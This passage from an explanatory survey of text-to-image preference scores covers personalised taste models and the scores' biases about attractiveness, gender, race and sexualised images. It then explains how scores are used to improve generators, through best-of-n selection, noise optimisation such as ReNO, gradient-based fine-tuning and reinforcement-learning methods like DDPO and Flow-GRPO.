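The weights are also better at predicting a user's choices than at explaining them. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers simulated five users whose choices followed known weights on five existing scores, including CLIP and PickScore. After 100 choices from each user, the program correctly predicted about 90% of the rest, but it often got the weights wrong. For one user, it set the PickScore weight to 0.44 when the true value was 0.22, and set another weight to zero when the true value was 0.11. Several scores tend to rise and fall together, so different sets of weights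 can lead to nearly the same choices.

To test whether the personal scores could improve images, the researchers adjusted Stable Diffusion 3.5's starting noise to raise each user's score. GPT-5.5 wrote a description of the user's taste from ten past choices and then judged which image suited that taste better. It preferred the adjusted images to ordinary ones 63.0% of the time. Adding a written profile of the user to the prompt, a much simpler method, achieved 55.7%. The users never saw the results, so we only know that the images suited GPT-5.5's description of each user's taste. PickScore, a general preference model, rated the adjusted images higher in only 47.6% of comparisons, so if the images did suit these users better, it failed to detect the improvement.

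### Ratings from people who disagree

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected new data for *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* instead of reusing Pick-a-Pic, where usually only one person judged a given pair of images. About 200 people rated some 5,000 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana on a scale from bad to excellent, giving about 70,000 ratings. Fifteen people rated each image, so the data show where tastes differ.

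The team trained a model that uses the image, the prompt, the person's age and other background details, and a vector representing their taste. A new user has no taste vector yet, so they rate 15 images, and the program averages the vectors of those images, giving more weight to the ones they liked. It then finds the five people in the training data with the most similar averages and blends their taste vectors into one for the new user.

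For 27 new users, this model was right 66.3% of the time about which of two images a person had rated higher, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Part of this small gain may be unrelated to individual taste, because the model, unlike HPSv3, had been trained on ratings of images from the same generators. Many of the errors involved pairs of images that a user had rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out such pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 80%, though HPSv3's accuracy also improved.

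A more direct test used pairs on which two users had opposite preferences. Any score that ignores the user must be right about one of them and wrong about the other, so it gets exactly 50%. The personalised model got 55.2% for new users, so having fifteen ratings from a person helped only a little. Even for users whose earlier ratings it had trained on, who had rated hundreds of images on average, it got only 61.4%.

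Unlike the evaluation with GPT-5.5, this study used real users. A language model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a chosen score, and six people from the training data compared 7,650 pairs of the resulting images. The ratings below are on the Elo scale.

| Images | Rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimised for one of the other five | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
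| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |

Images made for the person judging led images made for somebody else by 27 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons between them. The images made for other people scored 22 points higher than the unoptimised ones, so nearly half of the total improvement came from things that all six people liked. Taste varied between people in this experiment, but a good model of shared taste would have provided much of the benefit.

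The model can also predict the taste of a whole group. When Maerten and colleagues optimised images for younger users, the colours became more saturated. They infer that general preference models favour strong colours because the people who supplied the training data liked them. That would fit HPSv3's young raters, although the evidence is a model's prediction of young people's taste, not a survey.

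*Premier* (2026) needs even less from each user, only eight images they have liked. Like the method for new users above, it represents a user's taste as a combination of tastes it has already learned. Human judges saw six images a user had liked and chose which new image better suited that user and the prompt. They preferred *Premier*'s images to those of competing methods. But these judges were guessing at someone else's taste, and the annotators who tried that on Pick-a-Pic were not especially good at it.

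### More comparisons without more people

Personal data will always be scarce, and *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, November 2026) proposes a way to get more out of each recorded choice. It uses "local preference neighborhoods", which are sets of altered copies of a single image, not groups of users with similar tastes. For every image that a person preferred, a program makes 100 copies and applies between 3 and 11 changes to each, such as blur, noise, distortion or altered colours. It keeps a varied selection of the copies that differ clearly from the original, and training treats each of these as worse than the original.

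This works well for average taste. Three annotators ranked images from three versions of Stable Diffusion XL for 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts. The version trained on the extra comparisons came first about 60% of the time, while the original model and the version trained only on the original choices each came first about 20% of the time.

The method could make results worse for users whose wishes differ from average taste. The program labels a blurred or discoloured copy as inferior even if the user wanted blur or strange colours. Training on many such examples strengthens a generator's bias against them. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that preferences vary between people and situations, and leave personalised neighbourhoods to future work.

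### Taste and purpose

Even a perfect record of someone's taste may not show what they want from the next image. Suppose the shop owner has spent months making sunlit street scenes to hang in her living room. A model trained on those choices would rank the cobbled street above the outline with more confidence than PickScore does, and it would be wrong, because this time she needs a stencil. Keeping such a record could also put her privacy at risk, as *Personalize at Test Time* warns that both the record and the weights derived from it can expose sensitive information.

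In their ICML slides, Guo and colleagues call for a simpler remedy, a control that lets users decide how strongly general taste affects their images. The shop owner could turn it down for the stencil and up again for the living room, without giving anyone a record of her choices. She would still have to describe the outline in her prompt, and the result would depend on how well the generator followed that description.

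## How do the scores treat images of people?

Suppose the shop owner next wants a picture for her website and types "a mechanic repairing a bicycle". The prompt leaves out the mechanic's age, sex, race and looks, so the generator has to fill them in. A score that favours warm light does little harm when the prompt doesn't specify the lighting, but a score that favours certain kinds of people ranks images partly by who is in them. Optimising a generator for that score then changes who appears in its images. Researchers have found such effects for attractiveness, gender and race, though they disagree about some of them.

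### Attractive faces as better images

People tend to credit attractive faces with unrelated virtues such as kindness or intelligence, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. The bias seems to extend to judging whether a picture is genuine. In *Too beautiful to be fake* (2025), researchers told 150 people that some of 109 photographs of faces were AI-generated, although all showed real people. The participants were less likely to call an attractive face fake.

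Mannering and colleagues tested whether attractiveness also affects the rankings that preference datasets record. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and used the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The participants then rated how attractive they found each face, from 0 to 100.

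The most informative comparison is between two real photographs in the same set, because neither can contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. If attractiveness made no difference, a result this strong would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The tendency was weaker among people told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" than among those told to rank by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.028). This difference is less certain because it compares two groups within an already small sample. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face as more attractive because they had already ranked it first.

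To estimate what this could do to a leaderboard, the researchers treated the photographs and the generated faces as two competing generators and computed Elo ratings from the participants' rankings. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of two selections of faces:

| Selection | Average attractiveness, real and generated | Rating of real faces | Rating of generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces, more attractive generated ones | 34 and 68 | 1438 | 1562 |
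| More attractive real faces, less attractive generated ones | 64 and 54 | 1506 | 1494 |

In the first contest, the generated faces led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons against real photographs. But Mannering and colleagues chose the faces to make the difference in attractiveness large. Two generators on a real leaderboard would rarely differ so much, and many of the prompts there don't involve faces. So they present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as a measurement of how far existing ones are wrong.

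### From the raters to the scores

If people choose attractive faces, a model trained on their choices should learn to do the same. To check this, Mannering and colleagues used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as "young", "oval face" or "attractive", one at a time in 100 face photographs. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly each score rose or fell with each edit.

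| Score | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

For every preference model except ImageReward, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than attractiveness. For CLIP, attractiveness was not among the top five attributes. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all started from CLIP, so their link between attractiveness and score probably came from the human choices they were trained on. The instructions for ImageReward's raters put less weight on personal taste, which may explain its lower correlation with attractiveness.

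An editing program that makes a face more "attractive" may also smooth the skin or make the face look younger. Real photographs avoid this problem, and on two collections of them HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The correlations were also modest for ordinary generated portraits, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35 across four preference models and five generators. They were mostly lowest for FLUX.2, one of the newer generators.

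The bias also depends on the prompt. When a language model wrote a separate description of each edited face, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. A user who describes the mechanic in detail should therefore get less biased scores than one who types only "a mechanic".

Even a modest preference for attractive faces can outweigh visible faults. The researchers compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, with an unattractive one from GPT Image 2. PickScore gave the Stable Diffusion face 20.52 and the other 20.03, even though the Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises and odd teeth. PickScore's formula predicts that people would choose the Stable Diffusion face about 62% of the time.

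### Asking for an unattractive face

In the next experiment, Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 as the reward for ReNO, a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model, trained on photographs that people had labelled, estimated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps for the generator PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 took the prompt as input but still gave higher scores to the images that contradicted it.

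HPSv2.1 may have inherited CLIP's weakness with negation, so it may barely distinguish "unattractive" from "attractive". But faces also became more attractive when the prompt was just "a photo of a face", so this weakness can't be the whole explanation.

The optimisation also changed the apparent gender and age of the faces. In a smaller test with 300 portraits, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, according to a classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. If the people who labelled the photographs found young women most attractive, a shift towards young women would itself raise the estimated attractiveness.

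### More sexualised images of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, with several scores and three generators that make an image in one step. Their prompts were harmless, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". They used a classifier to check for sexual content before and after optimisation, and counted an image as sexualised if the classifier put it in any category above neutral, so the count includes mild cases as well as nudity.

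Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labelled as sexualised by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier might flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, so the researchers also measured how much of each visible body was bare skin. This proportion rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the difference is unlikely to be due only to classifier bias.

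PickScore's training data is a plausible cause, since the images Pick-a-Pic's users preferred included sexualised pictures of women. Nobody has tested this by retraining PickScore without those pictures. The aesthetic score and ImageReward also raised the rate of sexualised images more for women than for men on one of the generators, SD-Turbo, so the problem isn't confined to a single dataset.

### Matched images

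Optimisation shows what a score does to images, but it also depends on the generator. A more direct test is to score existing images that differ only in the person's race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of such matched images, some showing only faces and others showing people at work. For each score and prompt, they fitted a formula:

score = starting value + race effect + gender effect + combined effect

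The combined effect captures cases where images of Black women, for example, score higher or lower than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. The researchers first rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. A gender effect of 0.4 for "a photo of a nurse" would mean that images of women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than matching images of men.

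Prompts that named an occupation had the largest gender effects. The researchers compared these with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that scores tended to be higher for whichever gender made up most of an occupation's workers. But men also scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with mostly female workers, while the reverse did not happen. The gender effects were smaller when the image showed a uniform or a workplace as well as a face.

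A score could learn this pattern from pictures and captions in which most mechanics are men. The pattern helps match captions to pictures, but an image of a woman repairing a bicycle fits the shop owner's prompt just as well as one of a man. The effect is larger when the score is used to pick one image from many. Suppose 50 images show a man and 50 show a woman, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the men's average is half a standard deviation higher. In a random pair of one man and one woman, the man scores higher about 64% of the time, but the highest-scoring of the 100 images shows a man more than 75% of the time.

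Race affected the scores as well. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore instead ranked images of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype about character than a preference for certain faces.

Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. If one of these details consistently appears with one group, it could affect that group's scores. The similar results across three collections make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

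In an earlier test, Chen and colleagues edited pictures of people in various occupations and fields of study to change their age, race, gender and other traits, then counted how many pairs of versions got nearly equal scores. This happened for 57.4% of pairs with CLIP, 55.0% with HPSv2.1, 40.9% with ImageReward and 31.0% with PickScore. PickScore also separated images by wider margins in the rest of the benchmark, and a score that changes a lot with any difference between images will produce fewer nearly equal pairs, so its low share doesn't prove that it is the most prejudiced of the four.

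### Optimised images and race

In another optimisation experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether raising a score changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. Generators often draw White people by default, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor from a prompt that just asked for a doctor. They then adjusted this noise to raise each score.

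To classify the results, they used portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits in each of eight groups and assigned every generated image to the group with the closest average. These are the shares of non-White images that the method classified as White after optimisation:

| Score used as the reward | Classified as White afterwards |
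|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who appeared White in the starting images nearly always still appeared White after optimisation. When the researchers reversed the optimisation to lower the scores, non-White people mostly kept their apparent race. This suggests that the direction of the change comes from the scores, and not from unusual starting noise so unstable that any change would return the generator to its default.

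The exact percentages are less reliable. Optimisation can change an image's lighting and style, which may affect which group's average is closest. HPS is a version of CLIP, so optimising for it might move an image's CLIP vector more than it changes what a person would see. ImageReward has a different starting model and still shows a large effect, but the numbers would be more convincing if human viewers checked the images. The experiment also used only one optimisation method and three one-step generators, all much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. These generators copy larger models and may have their own biases.

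Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, had already tested some of the same scores and got partly different results. They used FLUX to generate 100 images for each of many prompts, such as one for an East Asian woman baking cookies. They scored the images against a version of the prompt that left out the person's gender or ethnicity. On average, the scores for men differed from those for women by these amounts:

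| Score | Men's score minus women's, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 |
| CLIP | −0.07 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 |
| PickScore | −0.12 |

HPSv2.0 clearly favoured men, while its update, HPSv2.1, slightly favoured women, so a finding about "HPS" may hold for only one version. The slight preference for women fits the earlier result that optimising for HPSv2.1 turned male faces into female ones.

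The team also looked for the source in the training data. In HPD v2 pairs that showed a man and a woman, people more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, such as cooking or reading. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Each dataset's preference matches that of the models trained on it, but 11 of 18 could easily be chance.

Cai and colleagues converted the scores into shares for seven ethnic groups, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%. All the shares were between 10% and 18%. White people's share was 10.1% with HPSv2.0 and 12.4% with HPSv2.1, which conflicts with the finding that HPS ranks White people highest. Some of the conflict may come from the images, which showed people doing everyday activities and were not matched pairs. So far, there is better evidence that the scores vary with race than that they always favour the same group.

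### Ratings behind an aesthetic score

Some scores affect who appears in a generator's training images. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, made an aesthetic predictor that rates an image from 1 to 10 using only its CLIP vector. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by this score.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had rated at least 4.5 with the captions of the roughly 625,000 rated 6.5 or higher. Researchers often use this top group as high-quality training data. Captions mentioning women were more common in it than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. In the top group, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

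Caption counts can't show whether the predictor reacts to the person or to the kind of picture, because captions of carefully lit portraits, for instance, might mention women more often. The face-editing experiment by Mannering and colleagues helps separate the two because it changed attributes of the same photographs. Blond hair and earrings tended to raise the aesthetic score, while a moustache tended to lower it.

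Taylor and colleagues also traced the sources of the predictor's training ratings. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members had rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were generated images rated by AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active of these volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the design by looking at the results and combined the datasets according to what he called his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a new one by January 2026.

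### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting a preference model's output instead of training it again:

adjusted score = score + a × attractiveness + b

A program chooses a and b to limit both the squared change in the scores and the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score. Limiting the change helps the scores keep their useful information. The mutual information is zero if knowing how attractive a face is doesn't help predict its adjusted score.

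Suppose this gives a = −2 and b = 1. A slightly blurred portrait with an attractiveness of 0.9 scores 9.0, and a sharper portrait with an attractiveness of 0.3 scores 8.5. The adjusted scores are 9.0 − 1.8 + 1 = 8.2 and 8.5 − 0.6 + 1 = 8.9, so the sharper portrait now ranks higher.

The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 portraits from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. No combination of preference model and generator had a correlation above 0.11 afterwards.

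The correction depends on a model that estimates attractiveness, so it inherits that model's biases. Developers would also have to switch it off when a prompt asks for an attractive or unattractive face. The test measured only the correlation, not whether the adjusted scores match people's preferences better. The adjusted scores might match existing preference data less well, because the people who supplied it also chose attractive faces.

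Better data could prevent some of the bias. For example, raters could judge fidelity instead of beauty. But changing that instruction alone won't remove all of the bias. ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness of the five preference models, yet optimising for it made most non-White people appear White.

Cai and colleagues deliberately trained a score to favor women, to counter their video generator's bias toward men. The generator showed men in about 90% of videos when the prompt gave a person's ethnicity but not their gender. They built a dataset of 2.94 million pairs in which the image of a woman was always marked as preferred, trained a score on it together with ordinary preference data, and tuned the generator on that score. The share of men fell to about 65%. Tuning on HPSv2.1, which was not designed for this purpose, reduced it to about 61%. Either score would probably worsen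 the imbalance in a generator that already drew mostly women, so developers would need to measure each generator's imbalance before choosing a correction.

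## How are the scores used to improve images?

If the shop owner's generator makes a hundred pictures of a bicycle leaning on a red door, a developer can give her the one that scores highest. The developer can also adjust the starting noise to raise the score, or retrain the generator so that its images score higher in general. Each method optimizes the score more strongly than the one before, because it can move further from the images the generator would have made anyway.

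Some methods need only each image's score. Others also need the score's gradient, which lists how much the score would rise or fall with a slight change to each number in the image.

| Method | What changes | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Which image the user gets | A score for each image |
| ReNO | The starting noise of one image | The score's gradient |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | The generator | The score's gradient |
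| DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT | The generator | A score for each image |
| Diffusion-DPO | The generator | Preference pairs |

### Keeping the best of many images

Best-of-n selection means generating n images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. To test this with PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. They combined five starting noises with 20 templates. One template was the prompt alone, while others added words such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". Annotators then compared PickScore's choice with other images:

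| PickScore's choice compared with | How often people preferred PickScore's choice |
|---|---|
| A random image from the plain prompt | 71.4% |
| A random image from a random template | 82.0% |
| CLIP's choice | 71.3% |
| The aesthetic predictor's choice | 85.1% |

With 100 prompts, each figure could be off by 7 to 9 percentage points. The comparison with CLIP is the most direct, because both scores selected from the same hundred images. The first row combines the effects of selection and the templates. The templates may have made the average image worse, since random templated images lost more often than plain ones.

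The images selected with PickScore also did fairly well on other scores. They had a higher aesthetic score than the images selected with CLIP for 68.5% of the prompts, and a higher CLIP score than those selected with the aesthetic predictor for 90.5%.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with ImageReward, on prompts with 9, 25 or 64 images each. On average, annotators preferred ImageReward's choices to random images 77.1% of the time and to CLIP's choices 69.3% of the time.

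Selection soon takes many more images for a smaller gain. If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best image is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when chosen from 10 images, 2.5 from 100, and 3.2 from 1,000. Selection also can't find an image the generator never makes. If all hundred pictures show a sunlit street, the shop owner won't get her outline.

### Selecting images for training

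Developers can also use scores to select the images that a generator learns from, as Stability AI did with LAION's aesthetic score. A method called RAFT has the generator produce images, keeps the ones with the highest scores, trains the generator on them, and repeats the process. Another method keeps all the images but gives those with higher scores more weight in training.

Xu and colleagues compared these methods using ImageReward as the score and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator. People ranked the results for 466 prompts from real users:

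| Training method | How often people preferred it to the original generator |
|---|---|
| Filtering, with poor images labelled as "weird" | 55.2% |
| Weighting images by their score | 39.5% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |
| ReFL | 58.8% |

RAFT got worse with every round. Xu and colleagues developed ReFL, so they had a reason to tune it more carefully than the other methods. Weighting and RAFT had worked in their developers' own experiments, which didn't use prompts from real users.

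### Adjusting the starting noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, searched for better starting noise instead of generating many images and hoping for a good one. The generator stays fixed. A program makes an image, scores it, and calculates how each number in the noise affected the score. It then changes every number slightly in the direction that raises the score, which is called gradient ascent:

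new noise = noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃ + λ₄R₄]

R₁ to R₄ are the image's scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, the λs are their weights, and η sets the size of the change. If two of the noise values are 0.5 and −1.0, and their gradients are 0.2 and −0.1, then with η = 1 the values become 0.7 and −1.1. ReNO makes 50 such changes and keeps the highest-scoring image.

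The term K keeps the noise similar to the random noise that the generator saw in training:

K(noise) = (d − 1) × log(length) − length² / 2

Here d is the number of values in the noise, and the length is the noise's length as a vector. For a grid of 16,384 values, K is highest at a length of about 128, which is close to the length of almost any random noise of that size. K doesn't restrict the pattern of the noise, so the search can still find patterns that would rarely occur by chance.

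To find the gradient, the program must work backwards from the score through every denoising step. If each of 50 steps multiplies the gradient by 1.2, the gradient ends up about 9,100 times as large, and if each multiplies it by 0.8, it almost disappears. ReNO avoids this by using generators that make an image in a single step. Earlier methods that optimised the noise of ordinary generators took 10 to 40 minutes per image, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds.

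The effect depends on the score. Eyring and colleagues tested each one separately on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They measured how well the images gave objects the requested colours, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the LAION aesthetic score:

| Score optimised | Colours | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
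| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

ImageReward's large gain on colours should be treated with some caution, because the colour test uses a version of BLIP and ImageReward also started from BLIP. But optimising all four scores also raised SD-Turbo's result on *GenEval*, which relies mainly on an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62. In a user study on a standard set of complex prompts, people preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's ordinary images 77% of the time. These averages don't show side effects such as the changes to faces and bodies that other researchers found with ReNO.

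Eyring and colleagues also found that images from different seeds became somewhat more varied. But the search doesn't change the generator, so if the shop owner changes one word of her prompt, the program has to start again.

### Training through the score

Training changes the generator's weights, which are the numbers its network has learned. This takes much longer than optimising one image, but afterwards the generator can make better-scoring images at its normal speed. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use the score's gradient for this. In outline, they work like this:

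1. The generator makes an image for a prompt.
2. The preference model scores it.
3. The program works backwards from the score, through the image and the denoising steps, to find how each weight affected the score. This is called backpropagation.
4. It changes the weights slightly to raise the score, then moves on to other prompts.

The third step requires a differentiable score, one that changes smoothly when the image changes slightly. PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore are differentiable because they come from neural networks. *GenEval*'s result is not differentiable. If a few pixels become slightly redder, its detector still counts two bicycles, so the gradient contains no information about how to improve the image. A person's click has no gradient either, and *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes learned scores as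 differentiable substitutes for human preferences.

Backpropagation through the whole denoising process needs a lot of memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They estimated that Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte, compared with about 20 gigabytes for ordinary training, and they used two methods to reduce this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) roughly halved the memory by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, with about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed, reduced it to 15 gigabytes.

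But the gradient can still explode over 50 steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues used all the steps, training went wrong within two passes through the prompts, and the generator made the same image for every prompt. The usual solution is truncated backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through only some of the steps. The three methods choose these steps differently:

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through |
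|---|---|
| ReFL | One, chosen at random near the end |
| DRaFT-K | The last K |
| AlignProp | A different random number each time, from 0 to 50 |

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops generating an image at a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, predicts the finished image directly from there, and scores the prediction. The researchers chose this range by scoring predictions made throughout the process. In the first 15 steps all the predictions scored badly, but after 30 steps the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL also continues ordinary training on real pictures and captions so that the generator doesn't adapt too closely to the score.

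*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT and reported that training on only the final step (K = 1) gave the best results for the computation involved. In one variant, the program adds fresh noise to the finished image and repeats the last step, which gives a more reliable gradient without generating another image. Training on only the final step still changes the whole image because the generator uses the same weights at every step.

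The teams disagree about using only the final step. Xu and colleagues reported that it made training unstable and produced bad results. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an average HPSv2 score of 3.30 with random truncation, 3.14 with the last 10 steps and 2.91 with only the last one. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, using more than 10 steps made the results worse. The teams used different settings, and a method's score doesn't show which images people would prefer. Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that people preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's 71.2% of the time and its match to the prompt 65.0% of the time. This is some evidence for using more steps, though it comes from AlignProp's developers.

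A generator trained to raise these scores also applies what it learns to other prompts. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on HPSv2, using only the names of 45 animals as prompts, and it then applied the same style to other subjects. In a larger run, they combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The trained generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But it sometimes drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simpler style.

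The changes from training are stored in separate LoRA matrices, so a developer can weaken their effect by multiplying the matrices by a number below 1. At 0.5, the images look partway between the original generator's and the trained one's. This is close to the control Guo and colleagues wanted users to have over how strongly general taste affects their images.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

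Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error and needs only the score, not its gradient, so the reward can be people's ratings, a VLM's yes-or-no answers or *GenEval*. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), a well-known version for image generators.

DDPO treats denoising as a sequence of actions. The situation at each step is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy grid. The action is the choice of the next, less noisy grid. The reward is zero until the image is finished, when it becomes the image's score. The sampler adds a little randomness at every step, so several next grids are possible, and the generator's weights determine how probable each one is.

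*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting rule for changing the weights:

direction of change = average of [score × sum over all steps of the gradient of log p(next grid | current grid, prompt)]

This method uses the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, which the program can calculate without information about how the score is computed. If an image scores well, training makes every step that led to it more probable, whether or not that step helped. If the generator got the red door right in step 5 and spoiled the spokes in step 40, both steps get the same reward. Only averaging over many images separates the useful steps from the harmful ones.

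The basic form of the rule also needs new images after each change to the weights, because the old ones came from a slightly different generator. *HERO* (2024) describes how DDPO gets several updates from one set of images. DDPO adjusts for how much more or less probable each step has become since the images were made, and limits how far the generator can move from the version that made them.

When a score's gradient is available, training an image generator with it is faster than using reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses the gradient, than with DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. On the same four processors, AlignProp, another gradient method, reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

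### Comparing images for the same prompt

Raw scores are hard to learn from. PickScore gives most images a score close to 20, so multiplying each training update by the raw score makes good and bad steps more probable by almost the same amount. The effect of the part of the score that most images share cancels out over a very large number of images, but it adds a lot of noise when the number is limited.

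Flow-GRPO, from 2025, instead compares images in a group made from the same prompt. Each image gets an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images of a bicycle leaning on a red door have PickScores of 21.7, 21.1, 20.9 and 20.3. Their mean is 21.0 and their standard deviation is 0.5.

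| Image | Score | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7 | 1.4 | Much more probable |
| B | 21.1 | 0.2 | Slightly more probable |
| C | 20.9 | −0.2 | Slightly less probable |
| D | 20.3 | −1.4 | Much less probable |

Subtracting the mean also cancels any amount that a preference model adds to every score for one prompt.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. If the scores were 21.07, 21.01, 20.99 and 20.93, the advantages would again be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training would favor A over D just as strongly as before, even though PickScore's formula gives A only about a 53% chance of being preferred to D and people might not notice the difference.

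Many recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev, predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy grid towards a finished image. They usually follow this direction without adding randomness, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image and there are no alternative actions to learn from. Flow-GRPO therefore adds randomness to the steps in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

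### Weighting images by their reward

DiffusionNFT avoids calculating the probabilities of the steps at all. It works on the forward process, which adds noise to a finished image, as in a generator's original training. Because the program adds the noise itself, it knows the correct velocity for getting back to the image. Ban and colleagues, who used this method for Arena, give the loss as

loss = w × |v⁺ − target|² + (1 − w) × |v⁻ − target|²

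v⁺ = (1 − β) × old velocity + β × new velocity

v⁻ = (1 + β) × old velocity − β × new velocity

The old velocity comes from the version of the generator that made the image, and the new velocity comes from the version being trained. The weight w is between 0 and 1 and depends on the reward.

Suppose, for example, that velocity is a single number, the old velocity is 0, the target is 1 and β is 1. Then v⁺ is the new velocity, v⁻ is its negative, and the loss is lowest when the new velocity is 2w − 1. For an excellent image with w = 1, this is 1, so the generator learns to make that image. For a terrible image with w = 0, it is −1, so the generator learns to move in the opposite direction. For an average image with w = 0.5, it is 0, the same as the old velocity, so the generator doesn't change.

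Ban and colleagues calculate the weight from an advantage, but they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of images instead of the group's:

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × advantage / 5, kept between 0 and 1

If the batch also has a standard deviation of 0.5, images A to D get weights of 0.64, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.36. For the four images with nearly equal scores, the weights would all be between 0.48 and 0.52, so the differences between them would barely affect training.

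Each update of FLUX.2-dev used 48 prompts with 24 images each, or 1,152 images. Training ran for up to 150 updates, or about 173,000 images. To save time, the researchers generated these images at a low resolution and with 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 50.

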